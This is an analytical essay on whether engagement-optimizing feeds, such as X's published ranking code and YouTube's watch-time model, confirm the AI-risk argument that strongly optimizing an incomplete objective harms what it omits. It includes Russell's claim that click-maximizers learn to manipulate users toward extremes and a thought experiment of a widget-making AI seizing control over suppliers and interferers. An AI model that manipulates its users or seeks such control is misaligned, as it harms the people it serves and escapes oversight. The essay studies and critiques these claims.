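# Engagement-optimizing recommender systems as a test of whether strong optimization goes wrong in the open world

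## Why recommender feeds are used as a test case for AI risk

A recommender system is software that helps people choose among a very large number of items, usually by narrowing them to a short list. Vendrov and Nixon, in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, give the Facebook news feed, the YouTube homepage and Netflix as central examples. They treat search engines and shopping sites as less central because users type in requests there. Social media and video feeds order posts and clips separately for each user, largely by how much engagement each item will probably produce from that user. Engagement means recorded user behaviour such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and shares, and ordering items by predicted engagement is called engagement-based ranking.

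Published counts only approximate the number of people who use engagement-optimizing feeds. Kemp, in *Digital 2027 Global Overview Report*, counts 5.81 billion social media user identities in October 2026, equal to 69.9% of the world's population, but warns that these may not be unique people. Meta (2026) reported that an average of 3.64 billion people a day used its apps in September 2026, but that total includes WhatsApp, which people use mainly for private messages. Instagram, which does rank its feed, had passed 3 billion monthly users a year earlier, according to BestMediaInfo's *Meta Q3 ad revenue jumps 26 per cent as AI lifts engagement*. Meltwater (2026), a marketing analytics company, reports that the typical internet user spends 19 hours and 18 minutes a week on social media and online video.

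People who worry about advanced AI have long argued that a powerful system with an incomplete objective will do damage. They have mostly relied on thought experiments, because few deployed systems combined powerful optimization with a vague goal. Feed ranking looks like an exception, since thousands of engineers and a great deal of computing power go into raising metrics that Vendrov and Nixon describe as "only weakly correlated with what users care about". If the argument is right, feeds should have done damage by now, and researchers should be able to find it.

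### The argument from strong optimization

An optimizer searches the actions available to it for ones that score well on an objective, and optimization pressure is how hard and how effectively it searches. The argument assumes that nobody can write down everything people care about, so any objective covers some features of the world and omits others. Both kinds of feature draw on the same limited resources, such as slots in a feed or hours in a user's day, so a gain on one can often come at the expense of the other. A weak optimizer rarely finds such trades because it picks among familiar options, where the omitted features are at roughly their usual levels. A stronger one searches further and finds options that combine a large gain on the objective with a large loss elsewhere. It takes them because the loss does not lower the score. With enough pressure, harm to whatever the objective omits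 becomes the expected outcome. Russell's *Of myths and moonshine* (2014) gives the best-known statement of this idea, using King Midas as the illustration.

The argument that strong optimization of an incomplete objective goes wrong depends on a real conflict between what the objective includes and what it omits, at least among the high-scoring options. Suppose a feed fills one slot with the post that has the highest predicted engagement, regardless of accuracy. Suppose also that engagement and accuracy each follow a bell curve, with a correlation of −0.2 between them, so that engaging posts tend to be slightly less accurate. The most engaging of 10 posts will then be, on average, 1.54 standard deviations (SD, a measure of spread) above the mean in engagement and 0.31 SD below it in accuracy. The most engaging of 1,000 posts will be 3.24 SD above and 0.65 SD below, so searching a hundred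 times as many posts roughly doubles the loss of accuracy. If the correlation is zero, accuracy stays at the average however many posts the system searches, and if it is positive, accuracy rises. Whether such a conflict exists in real feeds has to be established from evidence about posts and users.

*dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the Alignment Forum, raises a related doubt. It is not obvious that optimization pushes omitted variables to extremes, and much depends on how unusual a value the objective calls for. The example is an AI that makes widgets. Conventional methods yield 10, efficient methods 15, domination of the world's widget industry 10,000, and taking over the world vastly more. A system built to maximize output has a reason to climb the whole list. A system built to make exactly 15 seems to have none, since an efficient factory will do. Yet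 if the score is −(v − 15)², where v is output, and if random events disturb production, the expected score works out as

−var(v) − (E(v) − 15)².

Ordinary competent management takes care of the last term. The variance term, however, keeps improving as the widget maker gains more control over suppliers, accidents and people who might interfere, so even a modest target can reward extreme measures. A feed ranker is a maximizer, since a higher predicted engagement score always counts as better. But its range of actions is much narrower than the widget maker's, because mostly it can only choose which existing posts to show and in what order.

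Grace (2022) points out in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that an imperfect objective does not by itself imply doom, because the objective may be close enough, and nobody knows how close it has to be. She uses faces as an example. A child who draws a face from memory may forget the nose, and the result no longer looks like a face. Machine learning systems trained on many photographs almost never do this, and their errors tend to be small. Similarly, a list of human values written from memory may lack something essential, while values learned from plentiful data may be only slightly off.

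Recommender systems that optimize for engagement combine a learned model with an objective chosen by people. The model learns from large amounts of data what people will click, and may learn it very well. But someone chose clicks as the thing to predict, and that choice could leave out something important.

Evidence from feeds could not confirm the most extreme version of the argument. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates an extinction-level variant, in which pursuing virtually any goal far enough would end in human extinction, but takes no position on whether it is true. Grace's outline of the basic case for catastrophe has separate parts on whether future systems will have goals in the relevant sense, whether those goals will be bad,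 and whether such systems could take control from humans. Feeds are mainly relevant to the part about bad goals. They can show whether strongly optimizing an incomplete objective in ordinary commercial use led to real losses in what the objective omitted.

### Why Go and protein folding are weak tests

AI systems have applied very strong optimization in other domains without such trouble. A Go program can search as hard as its hardware allows, and it plays better Go as a result. The rules determine who won every finished game, so the program's objective is the same as what its designers want. Protein structure prediction is similar, because a program's predicted atom positions can be checked against laboratory measurements of the same protein. The objective matches the goal slightly less closely there, since someone who wants a drug needs more than a correct structure.

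Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports Russell's view that successes at games such as Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!* do not remove the difficulty of writing human goals into a reward function. That seems right but incomplete. These successes are good evidence that optimization can be strong, but they reveal little about what it does when the goal is vague, because the objective in these games was nearly the same as the goal.

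A feed optimizes a proxy objective, a measurable quantity used in place of what is actually wanted. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) calls engagement a common proxy and gives the example of video recommenders that aim to prolong viewing to raise advertising revenue. In its model, the platform's payoff from a session is the sum y₁ + y₂ + … + y_T, where each term is the engagement from one interaction. The sum does not include what the user watched or whether she was later glad she had watched it.

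The usual defence of engagement as a proxy is that behaviour shows what people want. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. The two can differ, as when someone watches forty short videos in a row and says afterwards that she would rather have gone to bed. Platforms can collect stated preferences too, for instance by asking users whether a post was worth their time. The answers are known as surveyed value, and a model can predict them for posts that nobody was asked about.

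*Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) distinguishes behaviour from preference and value, and proposes a reason why engagement, as a proxy for what people want, should err in a particular direction. Fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. A system that learns to predict behaviour will therefore learn mostly about reactions. This mechanism is proposed, not measured, but under it the posts with the highest predicted engagement would tend to be ones that people react to but do not want on reflection. That would supply the conflict between engagement and what people want that the argument from strong optimization needs.

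A feed also influences the behaviour it predicts, whereas predicting a protein's shape does not change how the protein folds. Users' clicks become training data, the retrained system changes what they see, and what they see affects their next clicks. Creators notice which posts do well and make more like them. Over time, recommendations may even change what users want, an effect researchers call preference shift. A feed is therefore an open-world system, meaning that it acts in a setting its designers cannot fully describe, and that setting includes the people whose behaviour supplies the score.

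Lerman illustrates the effects of such loops with the MusicLab experiment, in which participants evaluated songs by unknown artists. The site ranked songs by earlier downloads, so a song that happened to do well early on moved up the list and got more downloads. Songs' popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site, and their quality, as measured in a control condition, predicted it poorly. This complicates the argument about strong optimization, because the ranking was a simple popularity list with no personalization and very little optimization pressure. Feedback from people may be enough by itself to make popularity a poor guide to quality, so a bad outcome on a modern feed might be due less to the optimizer's power than the AI-risk reading implies.

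### What would count as a specification failure

Loosely, a specification failure occurs when a system does well on its stated objective and badly by the intentions that the objective was meant to express. Three conditions make this exact enough to test:

1. There is an intended goal, and it is distinct from the metric.
2. Optimization raises the metric.
3. The result is worse by the intended goal, and it is worse because of that optimization.

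The first condition fails if a company wanted watch time for its own sake, even if its users were harmed. The second condition rules out bad engineering. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), which treats social media as a central case, argues strongly that the optimizer is competent and that the fault lies in an objective that covers too short a period and too few of the people affected. The companies themselves provide evidence that the second condition is met. BestMediaInfo reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told investors in October 2025 that AI recommendations were increasing engagement, with time spent up 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads.

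The third condition is much harder to establish. "Worse" requires a comparison, most naturally with a less optimized feed. Many experiments use a chronological feed, which shows posts from followed accounts with the newest first. A feed that optimizes a poor stand-in for what people want can still leave them better off than no ranking at all, in which case it does not meet the third condition. "Because" requires causal evidence, and coincidence in time is only a reason to look for it. Lerman observes that the spread of these systems "has coincided with troubling outcomes", among them rising mental health concerns and polarization, but grants that the causal effect of social media on mental health remains debated.

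Whether a feed has gone wrong also depends on whose goal it was meant to serve. That may be the company's goal, which might be to still have its customers in five years, the user's, such as an enjoyable half hour or news of friends, or society's. *Architectural Wisdom* says that engagement leaves out, among other things, the user's long-term cognitive health, the vulnerability of adolescents, the quality of public discourse, and the welfare of people who do not use the platforms but still suffer from misinformation and polarization. A feed could therefore meet the company's goal and fail society's. People disagree about which goal should count, so calling a feed a success or a failure means little without specifying the goal.

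Whether a feed is a specification failure is a separate question from how much harm it does. An engagement-ranked feed might increase affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own political side and toward the other, by 0.03 standard deviations. That is very small by the standards of this research, where 0.5 would be large. If the intended goal included social peace, this would be a minor specification failure. Compulsive use, meaning use beyond what a person on reflection wants and which they find hard to reduce, might be widespread and damaging even while the company got exactly the watch time it wanted. That would be serious harm, but not a specification failure by the company's own goal. The argument about AI risk depends on both questions, because a specification failure that did only tiny harm would show that the mechanism exists but give little reason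 to fear it in systems as powerful as these feeds.

Vendrov and Nixon made a rough estimate that people lose a million quality-adjusted life years annually (one such unit is a year of life in full health) by using existing recommenders instead of ones that served their values. They started from 2.4 billion user hours a day on Facebook, YouTube and Netflix, or 100 million person-years every year, and assumed that people's experience during that time was 1% worse than it would be on the better recommenders. They allowed that the true figure could easily be a hundred times larger or smaller. The assumed 1% compares existing feeds with better ones that nobody has built, so the result estimates a missed benefit, not the damage that the third condition concerns. Their essay had also blamed recommenders for harm to relationships, reduced cognitive capacity and political radicalization, but in October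 2021 they added a note conceding that the evidence for such concrete harms was "quite weak and speculative".

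## How an engagement-ranked feed works

Platforms assemble a ranked feed when a user requests it. Among large platforms, X (formerly Twitter) has the easiest process to follow, because in August 2026 it published the code for its For You feed and the weights it gives to different kinds of engagement. Outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, according to Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, in a TechCrunch report excerpted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. X kept other parts private. These include the systems that use the AI model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules, according to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X let outside researchers review the code before its release, but several commenters on Slashdot pointed out that nobody outside the company can check that its servers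 run exactly this version.

### Gathering candidates and predicting reactions

The first step cuts millions of posts down to a few thousand candidates, and a post that misses the cut cannot appear in the feed, however well it would have scored. X's documentation from May 2026, xAI's *x algorithm*, describes two main sources of candidates. Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows, and Phoenix retrieval searches posts from everyone else. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walkthrough of the August code by a writer working with an AI, explains how the search works. Phoenix represents each user and each post as a list of numbers learned in training, and fetches posts whose numbers are a good match for the user's. The user's numbers combine a lasting profile with recent activity, so a change in what someone clicks soon changes which posts reach the next stage.

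X also removes some posts before ranking. Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, lists duplicates, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts, posts containing muted words, and posts older than 48 hours. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* disputes the 48-hour limit, since the age limit seems to vary with the source of the post.

A larger model, a transformer like those behind chatbots, then examines each remaining candidate. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X adapted the model's design from xAI's Grok-1. For each user and post, the model makes about 60 predictions. Most estimate how likely the user is to take an action, such as liking the post, replying to it, reposting it, copying its link or following its author. Some of these are actions X would rather avoid, such as blocking the author or reporting the post. A few predictions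 are amounts, such as how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. The model scores each candidate without access to the others, so it predicts reactions to single posts, not to a whole evening's scrolling.

Twitter's older system had much the same stages but quite different models. According to the company's 2023 description, quoted in *Twitter's Recommendation Algorithm*, it fetched posts from several sources, ranked them with a machine learning model, then applied rules and filters. X's *the algorithm*, the repository for the older design, describes small "light rankers" that trimmed the pool of posts before heavier models ranked what remained. Hello AI's *X just open sourced its algorithm* describes hundreds of hand-engineered features, which are quantities that engineers thought would be informative and coded themselves. X says that the new system has no hand-engineered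 features and has dropped most of the old rules of thumb.

The new design is simpler but may be harder for outsiders to inspect. The 2023 code contained labels for whether an author was Elon Musk, a Republican or a Democrat, which anyone who could read code could find. If a trained model favours certain authors, that preference is somewhere in its parameters and can't be seen in the code. Partly for this reason, Gregor Wiedemann, in the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, judged an earlier release of the transformer version less transparent than it first appears. In discussing the 2023 release, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that two different algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two different datasets. Code released without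 the records of user behaviour therefore leaves out much of what determines a feed.

### Combining the predictions into one score

A list can have only one order, so the platform has to turn dozens of predictions about each post into a single number. X multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability that this user will take action i, and wᵢ is the weight on that action, which is positive for welcome actions and negative for unwelcome ones. Doubling every weight would leave the order of the posts unchanged, so only the ratios between weights matter.

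Twitter's 2023 weights are out of date but give a sense of the numbers. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile that leads to further activity. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works*, an independent reading of the code, gives the same figures for likes and replies. These figures come from a revised file. In the first version, a reply counted as much as 27 retweets, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, so the revision appears to have halved the weight of a reply. Some early readers of the code reported the opposite ordering, with a 30-fold boost for likes and almost nothing for replies. They had probably found settings for an earlier stage, which picked candidates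 by counting past engagement.

By August 2026 the weight on a reply was down to 5, while a like still had 0.5 and a repost 1. Suppose a user's candidates include a friend's holiday photograph, which the user will quite likely like, and a provocative opinion, which the user is less likely to like but more likely to answer. With invented probabilities, and only likes and replies counted, the scores are:

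| | Photograph | Opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a like | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Probability of a reply | 0.004 | 0.010 |
| Score with 2023 weights | 0.104 | 0.150 |
| Score with August 2026 weights | 0.070 | 0.065 |

With identical predictions about the user, the 2023 weights rank the opinion first and the 2026 weights rank the photograph first. The order changes when the weight on a reply passes about 5.8. The formula weights the act of replying, so a furious reply counts as much as a friendly one.

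X still gives replies a high weight in some cases. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes an extra 15 points on the reply weight when the post is original and its author and the user follow each other. This brings the weight to 20, higher than in 2023. Both posts would then gain, but the opinion would gain more (0.215 against 0.130) because it is more likely to get a reply.

The negative weights are much larger. Antipov gives −43.2 for tapping "not interested", −31.2 for blocking the author, −58.8 for muting the author and −234 for a report. Since 234 is 468 times the 0.5 weight for a like, people began to claim that one report cancels 468 likes. The day after the release, X added a note to the code explaining that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities for a particular viewer, not counts of what other people have done. On average, a viewer is over a thousand times less likely to report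 a post than to like it, so a report needs a large weight to affect the score at all. If the user had one chance in 10,000 of reporting the photograph, that would subtract 0.0234 from its score, almost half of what the chance of a like adds.

The figure of 468 still describes a trade-off between predictions. If the predictions are accurate on average, a post's scores, added up over everyone who sees it, come to 0.5 for each like X should expect and −234 for each expected report. One extra expected report therefore lowers the total as much as losing 468 expected likes. But an author cannot use the figure to work out how much reach a post will lose when someone actually reports it.

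Other platforms have described similar formulas. *Scaling the Instagram Explore recommendations system* (2023), by Meta's engineers, gives a weighted sum of the chances of a click and a like, minus a weighted chance that the user asks to see fewer such posts. Ben Smith's *How TikTok Reads Your Mind* (2021) reports on an internal TikTok document with a simplified formula that adds terms for likes, comments, playing time and whether the user plays the video.

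### From the score to the screen

X then adjusts the weighted sum in several ways. An author's highest-ranked post keeps its full score, the second keeps 62.5%, the third about 44% and the fourth about 34%, and this adjustment never leaves a post with less than 25%. These figures fit the expression 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ, where n is the number of higher-ranked posts by the same author. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75% of their score, as do replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. In the example with August weights, the photograph's score would drop from 0.070 to 0.0525 if it came from an account the user does not follow. The opinion would then rank above it, provided the opinion was an original post from a followed account.

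X then reorders the posts so that the feed contains fewer near-duplicates. The balance between high scores and variety depends on a setting that runs from 0, where variety dominates, to 1, where scores do. X sets it to 0.65. The reordering could raise engagement over a whole visit, because people may get bored of ten similar posts in a row even if each would do well alone. A company that cared only about each post's predicted engagement would not need this step.

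X can also lift one post to around 15th or 16th place if the post has fewer than 1,000 impressions and its author has fewer than 1,000 followers. Antipov describes this as help for small authors. It also gives X information about how users react to such posts. X only records reactions to posts it has shown, so without some deliberate experimentation it would keep learning about the sort of post it already favours.

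The ranker selects 50 posts and X shows 35. The surplus allows for posts that a separate visibility system removes after ranking. That system can show a post, put it behind a warning or drop it. It applies 26 more checks when the user does not follow the author, on the reasoning that wrongly hiding a stranger's post does less damage than wrongly hiding something the user asked to see. X then adds advertisements, and may reorder ordinary posts so that the advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

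The app records whether the user likes, replies to or reports each post in the feed, and these records become training examples, each covering one user and one post. Antipov reports that X counts a negative reaction for ranking only when the user saw the post in the home feed, so people who arrive through a link in a group chat should not be able to bury a post by reporting it together. Position also distorts the records, because people click more on whatever is at the top. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao et al., 2019) describes how YouTube added a small separate network to learn the effect of position, so that the main model would not treat it as interest.

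A quick refresh may change very little, because X keeps up to 750 scored candidates for three minutes and can build the next feed from them without running the model again.

### Predicting watch time

Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016) explained in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* that ranking videos by click rate tends to promote deceptive videos that people open and then abandon. YouTube therefore ranked videos by expected watch time per impression. An impression is one instance of YouTube suggesting a video to a user, and most impressions lead to no click and so no watch time.

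Their method adapts logistic regression, a standard technique for predicting yes-or-no outcomes. Ordinary logistic regression would learn the odds of a click, which are the number of clicked impressions divided by the number of unclicked ones. The YouTube team changed how much each training example counted. An unclicked impression counted once, and a clicked impression counted in proportion to the time the user then spent watching. Consider N similar impressions of which users clicked k, with watch times T₁ to Tₖ. The learned odds are then

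odds = (T₁ + T₂ + … + Tₖ) / (N − k).

The quantity YouTube wanted was the average watch time over all N impressions, which is the same sum divided by N. Call this average E, and call the click rate P, so that P = k/N. Then

odds = E / (1 − P),

which is roughly E × (1 + P) when P is small, and so close to E itself. If YouTube shows a video 1,000 times and 50 people click and watch for an average of 240 seconds, the total is 12,000 seconds. The true average is 12 seconds per impression, and the learned odds are 12,000/950, or about 12.6. The network's raw output is the logarithm of the odds, so YouTube only had to take its exponential to get an estimate of watch time.

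The approximation depends on people not clicking most of the videos they are shown. At a click rate of 50%, the odds would be double the true average. More importantly, the size of the error would vary with each video's click rate, which could put videos in the wrong order. A feed where every video plays automatically has hardly any unclicked impressions, so the method would need changes to work there.

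Watch time did not remain YouTube's only objective for long. By 2019, the system that Zhao and colleagues described predicted several things, including clicks, time spent, likes and the ratings users gave to recommendations. It combined these predictions into a score using weights that engineers tuned by hand. Some platforms now include predicted answers to user surveys in the same way.

X has been putting more effort into predicting attention. In the August code, each predicted second of viewing had a weight of 0.004. Taken at face value, five predicted seconds would add 0.02 to a post's score, as much as a 4% predicted chance of a like, although *A Like Is Worth 0.5* warns that the model may rescale its predictions. In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk had announced a ranking model that better predicts viewing time and a retrieval model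 trained to find posts that people read to the end. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* says that X has not disclosed how much influence either model will have, and that a heated argument can hold a reader's attention as well as a useful explanation can.

### Three layers of optimization

A feed involves at least three kinds of optimization: fitting a model, choosing weights, and testing changes on users. People often call all of this "the algorithm", as if it were one optimizer with one goal.

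Training adjusts the model's parameters to predict logged behaviour more accurately, not to raise engagement. A model that correctly predicts no replies scores as well as one that correctly predicts many. People still make important choices about which actions to record and predict, and which records to trust. The predictions begin to affect users only when the platform sorts posts by them.

X sets the weights that determine how much each predicted action counts. Each weight reflects both how much X values an action and how rare the action is, so the weights are not a direct list of the company's values. X also changes them often. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, a commentator who reads each release with the help of an AI, recorded five successive weights for "not interested": −43.2 in August, then −47.52, −52.272, −53.07 and finally −55.72 by about the start of December. The first two changes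 each made the weight exactly 10% more negative, and the last made it almost exactly 5% more negative. These round percentages suggest that people adjusted the weight by hand rather than calculating the best value.

The effect of such a change is also hard to judge from one weight alone. Over the same months, the weight on a like rose from 0.5 to 0.708, so a predicted "not interested" went from outweighing 86 predicted likes to outweighing 79. The penalty became weaker relative to likes even though it had grown. It became larger relative to the weights on a report and a mute, which stayed the same.

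Authors can also tailor their posts to the actions that the weights reward, and the company may then have to respond. Mick reports that X now labels posts that seem to fish for replies, shares or clicks, and that, according to X's description, a post with the reply label gets no credit for predicted replies. He could not confirm that the final setting needed for this was turned on. The best-known dispute over weights concerns the ones Facebook chose in 2018.

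The third layer is A/B testing. A company randomly assigns some users to a changed version of the feed, leaves others on the existing one, and compares what the two groups do over days or weeks. If the change improves the chosen measures without damaging others the company wants to protect, the company usually releases it to everyone. Covington and colleagues wrote that YouTube relied on these live tests for the final decision on a model, because their results did not always agree with measurements on past data. X's code can withhold a fixed percentage of post-and-viewer pairs for experiments, though the default is zero. Antipov notes that some settings for promoting new authors depend on which experimental group a user is in.

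A/B testing is itself an optimizer, since it searches over possible changes and keeps those that score well. Suppose a company tests 200 small changes in a year, and their true effects on time spent follow a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.1%. If the company measured each effect perfectly and kept every change that helped, it would keep about 100, with an average gain of 0.08% each and a combined gain of about 8%. Users would be unlikely to notice any single change. Suppose the changes also affect something the company does not measure, and these effects have the same distribution and a correlation of −0.2 with the effects on time spent. That quantity would fall by about 1.6% over the year, even though no one intended it. Real tests are noisy, so companies would keep some bad changes and reject some good ones, and the gains would be smaller.

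Testing can also detect effects that the model doesn't predict. The model estimates a reaction to one post, while a test can show that people in one group came back more often the following week, even if nobody knows why. If feeds have come to encourage habits that no engineer designed, testing seems the most likely cause. But an ordinary test is bad at detecting harms that take years to appear or that spread from one group of users to the other.

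People use their judgement to choose what counts as success, how long to run the test and what losses to accept. According to the TikTok document that Smith reported, the company's ultimate goal was more daily active users, and the two measures it used to pursue that goal were whether users come back and how much time they spend. Musk's October announcement came with a chart of "user active seconds", which he said were growing exponentially. IBTimes UK notes that nobody has independently verified the figures.

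The choice of success measure can override the choice of weights. Suppose X's staff raise the penalty on "not interested" because they think it will improve the feed, but a test shows that users then spend less time on X. If the company launches only changes that increase time spent, the staff will have to reverse this one, and the feed will go on optimizing time spent.

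## The case that feed ranking is a specification failure

People who call feed ranking a specification failure mostly accept that the engineers do their jobs well, but they think the companies chose the wrong thing to measure. They agree less about how a poor measure causes harm, and some of their explanations require the ranking system to do far more than others do.

### Explanations of the harm

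Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, traces the problem to how his field defines intelligence. Under what he calls the standard model, people give a machine a fixed objective, and the machine is intelligent to the extent that its actions are likely to achieve it. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that this model breaks down outside games and other artificial settings. He offers content selection on social media as "perhaps the clearest example" of why people must shape technology around human values rather than let technology shape them.

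A system that maximizes clicks could learn what each user likes, and Russell thinks it will also learn to change users over a long period so that their clicks become easier to predict. He expects people with extreme views to be more predictable, so users would drift toward extremes even though the algorithm's objective is not political.

Russell has made this argument more carefully over time. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In his 2021 Reith Lectures, quoted in New Statesman (2021), he said only that users with extreme preferences "seemed to be more predictable". Russell (2023), in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, cited theoretical analysis and simulations for the mechanism and common sense for the link with extremism. He added that nobody could run the large experiments needed to test such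 ideas, because the companies were secretive and would not work with researchers in good faith. By his own account, the most alarming version of the argument was still untested in 2023. That version also depends on the optimizer, whether the ranker or the testing around it, picking up effects well beyond the next click.

Russell's remedy is a machine that starts out uncertain about what people want and treats their behaviour as evidence about it. An engagement ranker also learns from behaviour, but it counts the click itself as success, whereas Russell's machine could treat a user's later regret as a correction.

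Vendrov and Nixon, writing in 2019, thought companies optimized clicks and time spent because these are easy to measure and improve. Their argument did not depend on long-term manipulation. They wanted feeds to serve what users would choose with more information and more time to think, and they asked why nobody had already built such a valuable feed. It might not make much money, it might be very hard to build, or it might be a public good, in which companies tend to underinvest. They settled on a mixture of difficulty and underinvestment. On that view, better feeds are inevitable once somebody shows that they are practical and profitable. They put the chance that their model was wrong in a way that dramatically undermined their analysis at about 30%. The most obvious way it could be wrong is that a feed people prefer on reflection earns less, which is the possibility they set aside.

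In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell describe a "recommender alignment problem", which is to match recommendations to the goals of users, system designers and society. One of their earliest examples is clickbait, which recommenders rewarded when they optimized for clicks. They found that companies tend to respond to such problems by having people label examples, training a model on the labels, and using the model to adjust the ranking. This has worked for a variety of problems, but only those that designers happened to notice, and often only after they were widespread. A fix can also create a problem that is harder to measure. For example, a company that switches from optimizing for clicks to optimizing for time spent, as YouTube did, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction.

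Lerman's 2026 version of the case assumes less about the optimizer. She calls the misalignment "functional, not intended", meaning the systems perform as designed but optimize signals that systematically diverge from what people value. She attributes this to the ease of predicting quick reactions and to feedback from users' behaviour, which she says together produce new effects across millions of people. Eating disorders are one of her examples. People tend to watch and copy those with high status, so pictures of idealized bodies attract envy and attention. The ranker learns to show more of them, and repeated comparison makes vulnerable teenagers feel worse about themselves. Lerman thinks polarization and poor mental health share this kind of origin, so treating them as separate problems does not remove the cause. She proposes these links but does not measure them.

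Those of these explanations that require a less capable optimizer are easier to believe, but we learn less from them about strong optimization. MusicLab's simple popularity list raised the same problem.

### A theorem about incomplete objectives

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the general argument into a theorem, which is best read as a claim about what follows from certain assumptions. They use feeds as their main illustration and claim that engagement proxies contribute to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarization. For this they cite the paper by Stray and colleagues, which Hadfield-Menell co-wrote. That paper mostly describes how companies modified their systems. It does not measure those harms, and it calls the evidence that recommenders create "filter bubbles" weak. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021) later released a version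 under the same title with both Vendrov and Nixon as co-authors, so the people making this case are less independent of one another than a list of their papers suggests.

In the model, a designer cares about L attributes of the world, s₁ to s_L. Her utility U measures how good she considers a state of the world, and it rises with each attribute. Limited resources restrict her to states s where C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with each attribute, so once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The designer can describe only J < L of the attributes, and she gives the optimizer a proxy that rises with those J and does not depend on the rest. The optimizer then raises the proxy step by step toward the highest value that resources allow.

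If this process settles, it leaves every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the optimizer could lower one further and use the freed resources to increase the proxy.

That need not be a disaster, because the lowest possible value may be tolerable. The main theorem gives the conditions under which it is a disaster. Call optimization *u-costly* if pursuing the proxy to its limit eventually brings the designer's utility down to u or below. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two statements are equivalent:

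- For every utility level u, the set of feasible states with utility of at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded.
- For every u, every continuous proxy that rises with the attributes it covers but omits at least one, and every omitted attribute, there is some threshold such that optimization is u-costly whenever that attribute's lowest possible value is below the threshold.

Compactness means, loosely, that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. Diminishing returns guarantee this under some further technical conditions. If this holds, and something the designer left out of the proxy can get bad enough, optimizing the proxy will eventually push her welfare below any given level.

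An example with two attributes shows how this works. Suppose a designer cares about engagement e and value to users v, both measured from a starting feed at zero, and counts a point of each equally, so that U = e + v. Suppose e cannot go below zero and the constraint is

v + e²/20 ≤ 0.

The first points of engagement cost users little, and later ones cost them more and more. The proxy is e alone.

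| Engagement e | Highest possible value to users v | Designer's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −5 | 5 |
| 20 | −20 | 0 |
| 30 | −45 | −15 |
| 40 | −80 | −40 |

Utility peaks at e = 10 and then declines, while the proxy keeps rising. The optimizer stops only when v reaches its lowest possible value. If v cannot fall below −80, the designer's utility ends up at −40. If v cannot fall below −5, the optimizer stops at e = 10, which happens to be where utility peaks. With the same proxy and optimizer, the outcome therefore depends on how far v, the omitted attribute, can fall.

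Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content, and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and quality of engagement. This constraint fits their model only if no attribute can go below zero, which limits the damage. The best possible total is 20, with 5 of each attribute. A feed that starts with 2 points each of revenue and quality and about 6.8 each of diversity and well-being has a total of 17.6. Maximizing the sum of revenue and quality raises each to about 7.1, reduces diversity and well-being to zero, and lowers the total to 14.1. The example also assumes that the starting feed, with posts in chronological or random order, is high in well-being and diversity, but whether chronological feeds are better for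 people is one of the main points in dispute.

### How well real feeds fit the theorem

Real feeds do have limited resources, and probably no engagement metric covers everything a designer might care about. The theorem's other assumptions fit feeds less well.

The theorem describes what happens when an optimizer pursues a proxy to its limit. A company that raises time spent by a few percent a year could still be in the stretch where engagement and value to users rise together, or where value falls slightly but the added engagement is worth the loss. The theorem does not specify how long this stretch lasts. In the two-attribute example, the designer becomes worse off than at the start only after engagement has gone twice as far as it should.

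In the model, omitted attributes also affect the proxy only by competing for resources. But users who get nothing from a feed may stop opening it, which lowers engagement. A company that runs its tests for long enough should notice, and this limits how bad a feed can become for people who are free to leave. It gives less protection to users who find it hard to stop, and none to people who don't use the platform.

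Companies also change their proxies, as X did with its weights, whereas the theorem concerns a proxy that stays fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that changing it can prevent the loss. They define the sensitivity of attribute i as

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

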